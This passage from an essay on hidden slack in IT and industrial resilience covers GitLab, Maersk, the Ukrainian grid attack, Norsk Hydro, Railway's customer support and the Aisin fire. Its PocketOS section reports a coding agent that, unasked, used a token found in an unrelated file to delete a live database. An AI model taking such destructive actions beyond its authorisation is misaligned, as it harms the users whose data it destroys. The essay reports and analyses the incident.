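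Researchers can count how many doses two nurses checked and how many errors got through, but they have no comparable counts for problems that people notice outside a scheduled check. The first compromised release of xz appeared in late February 2024, about five weeks before Freund's message. Nobody knows how many other people saw slow logins in that time and carried on working, or how many backdoors elsewhere have never slowed anything down.

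## Old copies and manual fallback

The evidence about old copies is more detailed than the evidence about people who happen to notice things, because a colleague's glance usually leaves no trace. After an outage, engineers can say who made a copy, when, and what for. However, the evidence consists of single cases, and people tell the story more readily when a copy turned up. One of the best documented cases is the loss of a database on 31 January 2017 at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects for developers. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the events almost minute by minute, and they closely resemble the payment company's Friday night.

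### GitLab's accidental backup

GitLab.com ran on one main database and continuously copied every change to a standby database. That evening the main database came under heavy load, partly from spam and partly from a job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and someone had scheduled the account for removal by mistake. The standby fell behind and the copying stopped. To restart the copying, the engineers had to empty the standby's data directory and copy everything across again. They emptied the directory, but the copying program hung without any useful message.

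One engineer guessed that the earlier attempts had left files behind and decided to empty the directory again. At about 23:30 UTC, the engineer ran the command on the main server by mistake and stopped it after a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB. Another engineer later explained that the program normally waits silently until the main server starts sending, which neither GitLab's procedures nor the program's official documentation made clear. That engineer could have made the second deletion unnecessary but was absent that night, whereas the payment company had someone in the room who looked at the screen.

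The engineers then went looking for a copy to restore. The table lists what they had.

| Copy | What it was for | Condition at 23:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Standby database | Taking over if the main one failed | Empty, because the engineers were rebuilding it |
| Daily database dump | Restoring lost data | Missing |
| Daily disk snapshot by the cloud provider | Replacing a whole disk | GitLab had not switched it on for database servers |
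| Daily snapshot for the test system | Trying out changes safely | Sound, but almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot for the test system | Testing a way to spread the database's load | Sound, and about six hours old |

The dumps had failed because the dump program was the wrong version. It ran on a server that held no database, so the installation software could not detect which version GitLab was using and chose 9.2 by default. The database was version 9.6, so the program stopped with an error every time. It sent an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the required authentication. The failures went unnoticed because no one was responsible for testing the backups.

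GitLab had left the cloud provider's snapshots off because it assumed its other backups were sufficient, and because restoring from a snapshot could take days. This is a mild case of the overcompensation Sagan describes.

An engineer who wanted to run a load test made the copy that limited the damage. The automatic snapshot for the test system dated from 01:00, and the engineer wanted fresher data, so they made another by hand at about 17:20. GitLab had documented how to make snapshots, but no procedure required one that afternoon, so the hidden slack was in the timing. With the 01:00 snapshot, GitLab would have lost about twenty-two and a half hours of changes instead of six. If people had been creating records at a steady rate, the loss would have been more than three times as large.

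The test copies worked and the dumps did not, probably because of how often engineers used them. They loaded the snapshots into a running system every day and would soon have noticed an unreadable one, but they had no reason to open a dump until they needed it.

A copy made for one purpose can be hard to use for another. GitLab kept its test system on slow disks to save money, so copying the data back took around 18 hours. The routine that prepared test copies removed all webhooks, the automatic messages sent to other services when something changes, so that tests would not trigger them. The engineers had to recover the webhooks from the original snapshot in a separate step. They also moved every numbering sequence forward by 100,000 so that new records could not reuse the numbers of lost ones. The service was fully back at about 18:00 the next day.

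GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The code survived because it was in separate storage, so the company could recreate the newest projects in a basic form. GitLab had a recent snapshot only by luck. Afterwards it began taking snapshots every hour and planned to make someone responsible for the durability of its data.

### One controller in Ghana

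The Danish shipping company Maersk had far more copies than GitLab and came closer to losing all of them. In 2017 it managed 76 ports and 800 ships, almost a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. That June, malware called NotPetya reached its network. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), traces the infection to a computer in Odessa on which Maersk had installed M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. Attackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence had hidden the malware in the program's updates. The ransom demand it displayed was a disguise, since victims had no way to get their data back.

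Andrew Powell, who joined Maersk as its security chief the following year, said the malware did most of its damage within seven minutes (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*). Maersk's staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network.

The recovery team found backups for most of the individual servers. But it could not easily use them, because Maersk had lost its domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that map the network and determine who may use which system. Maersk had kept their data synchronised so that if one went down, the others could restore it. It had not planned for losing all of them at once and had no separate backup.

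Staff telephoned hundreds of IT workers in offices around the world until they found one intact controller, in Ghana. A power cut had disconnected that office from the network during the attack. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain. (In Powell's version, the surviving machine was in Lagos and went to Copenhagen. The handover in Nigeria may explain part of the confusion.)

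Even with this copy, the directory of users and machines took nine days to recover, which Powell considers far too long. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and full recovery took nearly two months. The company put its costs at $250–300 million. Nobody knows how much worse the outcome would have been without the controller in Ghana, because nobody had to try rebuilding the directory from nothing.

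A rough calculation suggests how lucky Maersk was. Suppose each of the 150 controllers was in a different office, and each office was offline 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the interruptions were unrelated, the chance that at least one controller was offline at any given moment was 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%. If each office was offline 1% of the time, the chance was 78%. These figures are invented, but they show that Maersk's protection came from unreliable electricity. Better power supplies at its remote offices would have been an obvious improvement, but would also have made it less likely that any controller survived.

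### Faults that spread

Synchronised copies protect against a fault that stays in one place, such as a dead disk, but not against one that can spread between them. For a fault that can spread, 150 copies are hardly better than two. Malware spreads over the network that connects the copies, and a mistaken deletion can spread through the synchronisation itself. In the terms used earlier for pairs of checkers, β is close to 1 for these faults. GitLab recognised this limitation, describing its standby as "primarily used for failover purposes and not for disaster recovery".

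Being out of date protects an old copy from such a fault. If a company keeps a single copy and overwrites it every hour, it loses only half an hour of work on average when a disk fails. But if an error goes unnoticed for a day, the copy will contain the error too. A copy overwritten weekly has a six-in-seven chance of surviving the same error, but restoring it loses several days' work. Keeping several generations of copies provides both recent and older versions, but takes more storage.

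Disconnection matters at least as much as age. Powell said that NotPetya's makers had designed it to destroy online backups, and recommended investing in offline ones. The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro lost thousands of computers to ransomware in March 2019 and rebuilt using a backup system that was independent of its main IT platform. That backup was an ordinary planned protection, so the contrast with Maersk has less to do with whether anyone had planned the copies than with whether the attack could reach them. The same test seems reasonable for an AI agent that makes a mistake. A copy that the agent's credentials allow it to delete is not a separate protection against the agent.

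Fire may also destroy two copies kept in one building. Jennings-Trace (2025), in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, reports that a fire at the government's data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 destroyed more than 850 terabytes of data that had no backup. The government also found that its recovery priorities were wrong. It had ranked systems by their number of users, and some important ones came back late. Officials have since re-ranked some 15,000 public systems by their effect on people's lives, according to 한 (2026) in *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*.

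A year after the fire, the responsible ministry aimed to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028 and was preparing to close the Daejeon centre in 2030, according to 한 (2026), in *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*. Until disaster recovery is in place, some of those systems may have to rely on whatever copies and workarounds their users happen to have.

### Restoring power by hand

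When no usable copy of a control system remains, people can sometimes do its work themselves. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control rooms of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. Operators watched the cursors move across their screens as the attackers opened circuit breakers at one substation after another, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a blackout.

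The attackers had also prepared to obstruct the repair. They wiped computers, flooded call centres with automated calls and scheduled the backup power supplies in some of the utilities' buildings to switch off. At the substations they corrupted the software of the converters that relay commands from the control room, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even if their computers had worked. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, calls this "blowing the bridges".

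The operators took their control systems offline and sent technicians to the substations to work the equipment by hand. Whitehead, Owens and colleagues (2016), in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*, write that this was the only way to restore power. The outages lasted up to six hours. The number of substations technicians had to deal with is uncertain. Whitehead and colleagues say operators lost remote control of more than 50, while SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 that went offline and think the true number is higher.

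Manual operation lasted much longer than the blackout. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US agency CISA, reported two months later that all three companies were still working under constraints. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the hardest-hit companies spent months in "manual mode" because they could not trust their networks.

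This fallback required breakers that a person could still close by hand, and enough people who knew how to do it safely and could reach dozens of sites in one evening. The manual controls were part of the equipment's design, so they were not hidden slack. The number of technicians is harder to classify. Distribution companies employ line crews for storms and routine faults, and those crews can also respond to a cyberattack, even if no one planned for that when hiring them. If a company cut its crews because remote control had made most trips unnecessary, the documentation for its substations would stay the same, but restoring power by hand would take longer.

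The number of sites attacked may matter a great deal. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off a single transmission substation just before midnight, and according to Slowik (2018) the utility switched to manual mode and began restoring power in 30 minutes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the attackers used different methods and the utility had a year's warning.

Besides manual work, unusually mild weather helped limit the harm in 2015. Sobczak and Behr note that temperatures were above 10°C in places where December is normally freezing. In a colder week, the same six-hour outage could have endangered lives. Hospitals and important government buildings also had generators, and many Ukrainians were used to power cuts.

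### Norsk Hydro's ring binder

Hydro had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries when the ransomware struck on 19 March 2019. The company shut down its whole network to stop the spread. Staff could not print, so they wrote the first warning notices by hand.

Hydro's business areas fared differently, depending on how much they needed the lost systems. In its statement a week later, Hydro (2019) reported normal production of energy, alumina, and primary and rolled metal, though the metal production took more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes that customers order, was running at 70–80%. Most factories did not depend directly on the central IT platform to run their machines, but they lacked information about whom they were working for and what to make.

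One plant, Lichtervelde in Belgium, had this information on paper because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed out all the orders every Monday to keep in a ring binder. The plant carried on more or less as normal, Hydro's managers explain in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Elsewhere, employees searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data.

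The binder is a clear example of hidden slack. It came from one person's distrust and duplicated records the company already had, and before March 2019 an efficiency consultant would have been right to call it a waste of paper. It was up to a week out of date, which hardly mattered for a factory with a queue of orders, but a week-old copy of bank balances would be almost useless without a record of later transactions.

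The company's largest aluminium plant, at Cressona in Pennsylvania, had no such binder. It presses aluminium through steel dies, and Hydro owns more than 50,000 of them, so without the orders nobody knew which dies to use. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how the plant's manager, Michael Hammer, got it working. Staff asked customers to resend their orders by text message or to private email addresses. Hammer set up old computers from storage to print them, and bought nearly all the printers, paper and cartridges at a local shop. The salespeople couldn't work without their own computers, so they put on safety gear and carried the printed orders to the machines. Staff used an old fax machine from a closet to receive suppliers' payment details.

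Other parts of Hydro improvised with copies too. Its chief information officer paid 5,000 employees in Brazil by reusing the previous month's payroll from an external system and removing people who had left. The result was "about 90% accurate". A plant at Magnor in Norway lost the software for its production line, and an employee of a similar plant in Denmark sent a copy on a flash drive. The copy was in Danish, but the electrician at Magnor got it to work.

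Workers with manual skills were harder to replace than software. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, told the Norwegian regulator that some machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired workers came back and offered to help. Molland thought Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and saw a case for putting some manual controls back.

Norwegian newspapers wrote that the pensioners had saved Hydro, but Molland would not go that far, and accounts differ on what the pensioners did. Briggs (2019) credits them with knowing the old paper system. Briggs wrote the feature, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, for Microsoft, which Hydro had called in to help. BloombergQuint reported that at Magnor the pensioners helped print and sort orders, which needs less special knowledge. Where the pensioners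 did have rare skills, the slack lasted only as long as people who remembered the old methods lived nearby and were fit and willing to return.

Molland says most of the group had to work without its systems for six to eight weeks. By the end of June, Hydro described its operations as largely back to normal, and it later put the total cost at about 800 million kroner. Manual methods kept most of the output going, but they were slow and took a lot of labour, much of it overtime. The chief information officer thought a company whose staff were unwilling to work this way might not have survived.

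Maersk's experience was similar, though its numbers are harder to interpret. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* quotes its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying that volumes fell by only 20% during ten days without IT, and that people handled the other 80% manually. But the attack paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports, so part of that 80% probably went through terminals whose cranes and gates still worked. At affected ports, operations stopped for days before staff began to use paper, WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts. Fraud Conference News' *Implementing the Lessons Learned From Maersk's Major Cyberattack* describes a customer service team that set up its own way of taking bookings and accepted more than 30,000. Its managers let it do this without an approved procedure.

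### When old systems are a hazard

Despite these rescues, NotPetya is also evidence against keeping everything. Some of Maersk's servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. The company's IT managers had warned about outdated systems and poor *segmentation*, the division of a network into parts so that trouble in one cannot easily reach the rest. They had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but the company never carried it out.

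NotPetya spread between machines partly by using EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, to exploit a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had patched newer versions of Windows and later patched some older ones, but the oldest never received a fix. NotPetya also used Mimikatz to extract passwords from a computer's memory, then logged in to other machines with them, including machines without the flaw. Old software made the attack easier, but updating every computer would not have stopped it. Steinberg and colleagues put more weight on segmentation, arguing that separate networks would have contained much of the damage. Hydro's experience supports this view. Norwegian rules required it to keep its power stations' systems separate from its IT platform, and those systems escaped the attack on the company.

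Forgotten things are also useful to intruders. CISA warns that the back doors into control systems are often "embedded capabilities that are forgotten, unnoticed, or simply disregarded". Apart from "embedded", this could also describe the payment company's old copy. Such a copy may contain card numbers or passwords, and if its owner has forgotten it, nobody is checking who reads it.

Whether to keep something old depends on four quantities. Let r be the chance per year that every planned protection fails and the old copy still works, and L the loss that it would then prevent. Let s be the chance per year that the copy itself causes an incident, and B the harm from that incident. Ignoring the cost of storage, keeping the copy lowers expected harm if

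r × L > s × B

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the payment company had a 1 in 200 chance each year of needing the engineer's copy, and that the copy would then save it $10 million. The copy was worth $50,000 a year. If a thief also had a 1 in 100 chance each year of finding the customer data on her disk, at a cost of $20 million, the expected harm was $200,000 a year. On these figures the company should have deleted the copy, even though it later saved the business. If she had encrypted the copy and kept it on a disconnected drive in a locked cupboard, the chance of theft might have fallen to 1 in 2,000 a year. That would have cut the expected harm to $10,000 a year and made the copy worth keeping.

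Disconnecting the copy reduces s, because an intruder can't reach it over the network, and increases r, because the fault that ruins the official backups can't reach it either. An old server that stays connected is the worst on both counts, because it gives attackers a way in and will probably fail along with everything else. Maersk's controller in Ghana was normally in this position.

The advice issued after the Ukrainian attack fits this pattern. CISA recommends turning off all unused services and closing unused connections. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities store known good copies of their control software in a vault, consider how many spare devices they need, and prepare to operate entirely by hand. An unused remote connection and a spare device in storage are both slack, but a remote attacker can use only the connection. A manual handle on a circuit breaker also adds almost nothing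 to the risk of a remote attack.

The danger returns when somebody starts using an old copy again. Hydro's attackers got in during December and waited until March, so a backup from January could have contained their software. The company checked and cleaned machines before connecting them to a new network, and three weeks after the attack it had only four working PCs in the United States. The flash drive from Denmark could also have carried an infection to Magnor, although the Danish plant had escaped the attack. An organisation that has lost its normal systems is under pressure to connect anything that works, when it is least able to check it.

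## Help from vendors beyond the contract

GitLab and Hydro found the copies that saved them in their own systems and offices. A company that rents its computing from a cloud provider often can't do this, because any surviving copy is on the provider's machines. Recovery then depends on what the provider has kept and whether someone there is willing and allowed to search for it. The payment company's vendor owed it no reply until Monday, but one of the vendor's engineers stayed on the phone. Help like this is hard to study because contracts don't mention it and vendors have little reason to advertise how often they give it. However, one case in April 2026 happened largely in public.

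### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described how it happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. It used a token, a secret string that lets a program issue commands in a customer's name, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove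 web domains and did not know that it also allowed deleting volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

PocketOS had backups of the volume, but they seemed to have been deleted with it. Railway's *Backups* documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy Crane could still use was three months old.

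Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This is weak evidence of what happened, because a model can produce a plausible story about a mistake whether or not the story matches the cause. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours. The agent had used an older route meant for programs, which deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but concedes that customers could not easily tell which kind to choose.

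On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS loaded the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and records from the payment company Stripe. The emails served as a backup of the reservation system, although nobody had kept them for that purpose. Stripe was still billing rental firms that had signed up since the backup was made, even though their PocketOS accounts no longer existed.

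Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. News reports therefore gave the incident a "30-hour" label, but the disruption lasted longer because the data came back only on Sunday. Cooper said his team restored it 30 minutes after he connected with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

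### Railway's disaster backups

Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for its customers, whether or not they have set up their own, in case hardware fails or a whole data centre is lost. He implies, but does not state, that PocketOS got its data back from one of these. He also writes that the agent's command made backups "look unavailable" on the website, so some of PocketOS's own backups may have survived too. Either way, a copy existed all weekend where the customer could not see it.

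Railway had planned the disaster backups and was paying to store them as ordinary redundancy, but for PocketOS they were hidden slack. The *Backups* page does not mention them, and they were meant for Railway's disasters, not for customers' own deletions. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), the contract for large customers, makes customers responsible for their own backups and warns them not to keep their data only on Railway. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published within a week of the rescue, even describes the old type of deletion as having had "no recovery path".

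Railway soon turned part of the exception into a rule. It gave deletions by programs the same 48-hour delay as deletions on the website, and delayed the deletion of backups as well. On 5 May, a customer deleted the wrong volume and asked for help on Railway's support forum (*Postgres DB Recovery*, 2026). An automated reply pointed to a restoration link that Railway had already emailed, so nobody at the company had to make an exception or read the request.

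### Two customers who asked for the same help

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another paying customer made the same call to the same interface. The customer explains in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that two volumes were in conflict and that deleting one was supposed to resolve it. The call deleted the wrong one, which contained the company's live data. The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup in its own infrastructure. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, that the documentation said so, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The employee did not mention disaster backups.

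Crane may have got his data back because his complaint drew so much attention. His post had more than 6.8 million views by 30 April, while the earlier customer had posted on a support forum. Crane's post was also unusually awkward for Railway, which had promoted a way to connect AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion.

Publicity could have helped without anyone at Railway acting cynically. Three things have to go right for a rescue to happen. Let k be the chance that the vendor still has a usable copy, a the chance that the request reaches someone who knows about it, and w the chance that this person may use it for the purpose and chooses to. The chance of a rescue is then

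k × a × w

If k is 0.9, a is 0.2 and w is 0.5 (invented figures), the customer has a 9% chance of getting the data back. If an outcry brings the request to the chief executive, a might rise to 1 and w to 0.9, which would raise the chance to 81% even though the copy on the disk is the same. The employee who answered on 13 April may not have known that the disaster backups could help, or may not have had the authority to order a search.

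But the comparison doesn't prove that publicity made the difference. PocketOS had set up backups of its volume. The earlier customer may not have, which might have left less to recover. Crane had also been tagging Railway's managers in public since the first ten minutes, yet the data wasn't recovered for more than a day, and most of the 6.8 million views may have come after Sunday. Perhaps the engineers needed the weekend to discover that recovery was possible, and would have told any customer who was still asking by then. It is also unclear how the earlier case ended. The customer had opened a duplicate thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, and marked it as solved, which could mean that Railway recovered the data privately, that the customer found a backup elsewhere, or that they were just tidying up. Railway's paying customers can open private threads, so any exceptions it made there would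 not be publicly visible.

A second customer tried to use PocketOS as a precedent. In early May, a business that runs science education for children in Atlantic Canada lost its bookings, customer records and accounts when someone ran a command that removed every table in the main part of its database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), the customer quotes Abdelwahab's post and asks for the same check of the disaster backups. The reply calls the two cases "very different scenarios" because the agent at PocketOS had destroyed a volume in Railway's infrastructure, whereas this customer's volume was intact and the database had correctly carried out a valid command. It adds that the refusal was not due to unwillingness to help, since Railway could not reverse single commands inside a customer's database.

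This explains why Railway couldn't undo the command, but it doesn't fully explain why an offsite copy from the previous day would have been useless, since that copy should have contained the tables. Railway may have been replacing its disaster backups too often to have one from before the mistake. Or PocketOS may have been saved by remnants of its deleted volume that nobody had erased yet, which a customer whose volume is still running wouldn't have, though the reply does mention a snapshot. The customer, who had saved the damaged files and begun their own recovery, accepted the distinction but complained that the post about PocketOS had implied that Railway "protects against more than it does". A well-publicised favour can therefore lead other customers to take fewer precautions, which is another example of Sagan's overcompensation.

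### Help without publicity

Other requests on the forum mostly ended in refusal. Around February 2026, a configuration tool deleted a customer's volume, and Railway replied that it could not recover data from user-initiated deletions (davidmreed, *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*). After the PocketOS incident, muckenhammer-create replaced a volume on 7 May and asked for any infrastructure-level snapshot (*Production Data Loss*, 2026). The answer was that backups are optional and that the new 48-hour window covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones.

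*Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* is a contrary case. The customer, mycal2, had a site that listed dental practices, and its database had turned up empty. Attempts to restore the backups failed because of a fault in Railway's software. On 20 June, Railway staff assured mycal2 that the backups were intact. On 25 June they admitted that the backups were empty, because the records had been deleted before Railway took the oldest backup. Railway's engineers then rebuilt the records of nine practices from deleted data that was still on the disk, but they couldn't recover some photo galleries and opening hours.

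Nobody outside the thread seems to have been watching, so a customer could get unusual help without a viral post. But Railway had reason to feel responsible, since its software had failed, its staff had wrongly said that the backups were intact, and the customer had been waiting for weeks. The case also weakens the claim that Railway can't recover data lost inside a working database, though it doesn't refute what Railway told the science education business. When a database deletes individual rows, their contents usually stay in the file until something overwrites them. Dropping whole tables removes the files, which are harder to recover.

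The customer was furious and asked about compensation. An employee explained that credits were not available on that plan but added $50 to the account anyway. The same employee had told the customer on 13 April that the deletion was permanent. This person evidently had discretion over small sums in June, but it is unknown whether they had any over disaster backups in April.

### The Aisin fire

Vendors and customers can also rescue each other on a much larger scale. Early on 1 February 1997, a fire broke out at a plant of Aisin Seiki, the only supplier of the proportioning valve, a small brake part used in every Toyota vehicle. Aisin delivered valves several times a day, with each delivery covering a few hours of production. CommerceNet's *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire* quotes Toyota's general manager of production control, who calls this arrangement a calculated risk that brought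 lower prices. Toyota acknowledged that it had not considered fire when calculating the risk.

Toyota had removed nearly all the slack between the valve plant and the assembly line, coupling them as tightly as it could. A long shutdown seemed unavoidable, but the assembly plants reopened after two days, according to *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, because companies inside and outside the Toyota group set up substitute production of the valve. Nobody had a plan for this, and the companies largely organised it themselves.

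Other companies began helping before anyone knew how large the task was. Most of the 36 fire engines came from nearby companies in the Toyota group, and Aisin's managers formed a committee to assess the damage while the plant was still burning. Aisin then gave its drawings to firms that were willing to try making the valves. These firms had general-purpose machine tools and people who could set them up for an unfamiliar part. One of the firms was Brother, which was known for sewing machines and had never made car parts. General-purpose tools made valves far more slowly than Aisin's specialised equipment, so it took many firms to replace one plant.

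Skill alone doesn't explain why competitors and firms from outside the trade interrupted their own work to help before settling a price. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) emphasises the relationships between suppliers, which studies of Japanese industry had neglected in favour of each supplier's relationship with Toyota. The suppliers had worked together on everyday problems, so they knew whom to call and what the other firm could do. They also expected to keep doing business with Toyota and one another for years, and each could imagine needing similar help.

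This makes the rescue less selfless, and probably more dependable. PocketOS had no comparable relationship with Railway and was one of its very many customers. Crane either had to give Railway a reason to care about this database or was lucky that it already did.

The Aisin fire became a favourite example in research on supply chains, and cases in which nobody could find a substitute are less pleasant to retell. The fire also destroyed only one plant and left its neighbours unharmed. The spare skills were spread across many firms, but many of those firms were close together, so an earthquake would have damaged many of the machine shops as badly as Aisin.

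### Mutual aid between electric utilities

Electric utilities in the United States have turned a similar kind of help into a formal system. When a storm brings down more lines than a utility's crews can repair, the utility requests help through a regional mutual assistance group, and other utilities send line workers and trucks, often from several states away. The utilities sign an agreement long before the storm. It typically requires the utility receiving help to pay the sender's costs and covers issues such as liability for accidents.

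An agreement like this removes most of the delay PocketOS went through. The utility knows which number to call, and whoever answers has authority to act on the request. Nobody has to decide during an emergency whether to waive a rule or who will pay. The companies can also practise and find out beforehand whether a visiting crew lacks a tool or doesn't know a local safety procedure. Because the arrangement is written down, someone has the job of maintaining it, so it is no longer hidden slack.

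Utilities generally remain free to refuse, however, and a company in the path of the same storm will keep its crews at home. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 hit so many companies at once that the regional groups could not supply enough crews, and the industry later added a national process for sharing them. The agreements also only share existing line workers, so if every utility cut its own crews because it could borrow from its neighbours, those crews would not be available to any of them.

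Mutual aid depends on work being similar from one company to the next. A line worker from Ohio can repair a pole in New Jersey after a short briefing, and a machinist at Brother could make a valve from Aisin's drawings. Another cloud company's engineers could not have searched Railway's storage for PocketOS's data, because only Railway's staff had access to the storage or knew how it worked. Mutual aid between cloud providers would have to consist of spare copies held elsewhere, agreed and paid for in advance.

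Cloud customers can buy some help in advance, mostly in the form of faster responses. According to Railway's *Support* page, customers on its Pro plan usually get an answer within 72 hours. Those who spend $5,000 a month can have an outage acknowledged within one hour at any time of day. Crane was angry about going 30 hours without an answer, but that is well within the usual limit for a Pro customer. The one-hour promise covers only the acknowledgement, so it doesn't guarantee that lost data can be recovered.

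### When many customers ask at once

In Railway's early days, Cooper personally greeted everyone who came in through its support link, as he recalls in Latent Space's *Railway* (2026). The company took 18 months to win its first 100 users. By spring 2026 it had 35 employees and three million users, about 86,000 per employee, and was adding 100,000 users a week. At this ratio, few customers can get even half an hour of an engineer's attention. Cooper says he would rather build systems than add staff.

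Suppose ten of the 35 employees could each restore a database in half an hour, the time PocketOS's reportedly took. Together they could restore twenty an hour. If a common-cause failure deleted 10,000 databases, they would need 500 hours, or three weeks around the clock. One script might restore them all if every customer had lost data in the same way, so the shortage is worst where each case needs a separate investigation. The dental site's case needed one and took weeks, even though it was the only case.

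Railway itself needed a vendor's help on 19 May 2026, when Google Cloud suspended its account by mistake. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) attributes the suspension to an automated action that affected many Google customers, none of whom Google had warned. Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 UTC and reached its account manager directly, and Google restored access at 22:29. A small business affected by the same action would probably not have had an account manager to call.

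Only the account was back after those seven minutes. Railway's disks were not all ready until 23:54, and its network was not back until after 01:30. Railway then had to restore services in stages, and the outage lasted about eight hours. The person with authority to lift the suspension quickly had no quick way to undo its effects. In TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*, a Railway engineer complains that Google took nearly an hour to engage. That is hard to reconcile with the timeline unless it refers to help with the later stages of recovery.

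The outage put Railway in the vendor's position, with thousands of other companies wanting something from it. Customers asked for compensation in youngsuk-kim's *Formal Request for Compensation Regarding the Recent Service Outage*. A bot answered first, explaining that their plan had no uptime guarantee and that the $5,000-a-month tier did. A customer objected to Railway using a bot to answer upset clients, and an employee apologised, explaining that the bot did not yet have information about the outage. Once the service was back, staff gave the same answer as the bot and refused credits to Pro customers.

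Five weeks later, the dental site received its $50 on the same plan. A company can afford that for one unhappy customer. If Railway had given $50 to one in a hundred of its three million users after the outage, it would have paid $1.5 million. Goodwill costs least when failures are rare and separate. When one event harms everyone at once, an exception for one customer sets a precedent for the rest.

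### Automated support and exceptions

Exceptions also need someone who can recognise that a case deserves one. In September 2026, pernorrgren, a customer whose course website had lost all its data, admitted in *Volume data loss* that nobody had set up backups and asked whether Railway kept any copy that customers couldn't see. The automated reply was better informed than the one in May, as the system had checked the volume, found it healthy and concluded that the loss had happened inside the database. But the reply stated that Railway could not recover data lost in this way, although its engineers had done so for the dental site in June.

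The bot may well have been right about this database. Automation did not introduce the refusals either, since employees had been giving much the same answer since at least February. An employee who relies on the documentation can only repeat it, as happened on 13 April, and the documentation did not mention the copies that mattered. But an employee who has doubts can ask a colleague in the storage team, who may know about something that nobody wrote down. An automated assistant can do this only if someone has given it a way to contact that colleague and a reason to do so.

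Automation could also increase the supply of help. The bot that pointed to the restoration link on 5 May answered correctly without taking any employee's time. Each such answer leaves Railway's few employees more time for unusual cases, but they can use it that way only if those cases reach them. These few public threads from one company can't show how often a bot turns away a customer whom a person would have helped. Railway would have trouble counting such cases itself, because a customer who believes the first refusal has no reason to write again.

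## How pressure for efficiency removes slack

Railway's small staff keeps its costs low in months when few customers need help from a person. Another storage engineer with time to look for lost data would add a salary every month but bring a benefit only after a failure. Even then, the accounts would not show the benefit, because they don't record avoided losses.

This imbalance can mislead even a careful manager. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $200,000 a year on a spare engineer, who would save it $10 million in a type of outage that has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year. On average, the engineer saves the company $500,000 a year. But a manager who cuts the position and changes jobs three years later has an 86% chance (0.95³) of leaving before any such outage, having saved the company $600,000.

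Someone has to decide to abolish a post, and the engineer can argue against it, but hidden slack can disappear without a decision or an argument. Nobody had the job of protecting the ring binder at Hydro's Lichtervelde plant, and it would have disappeared if the sales manager had retired or the company had asked its staff to print less.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

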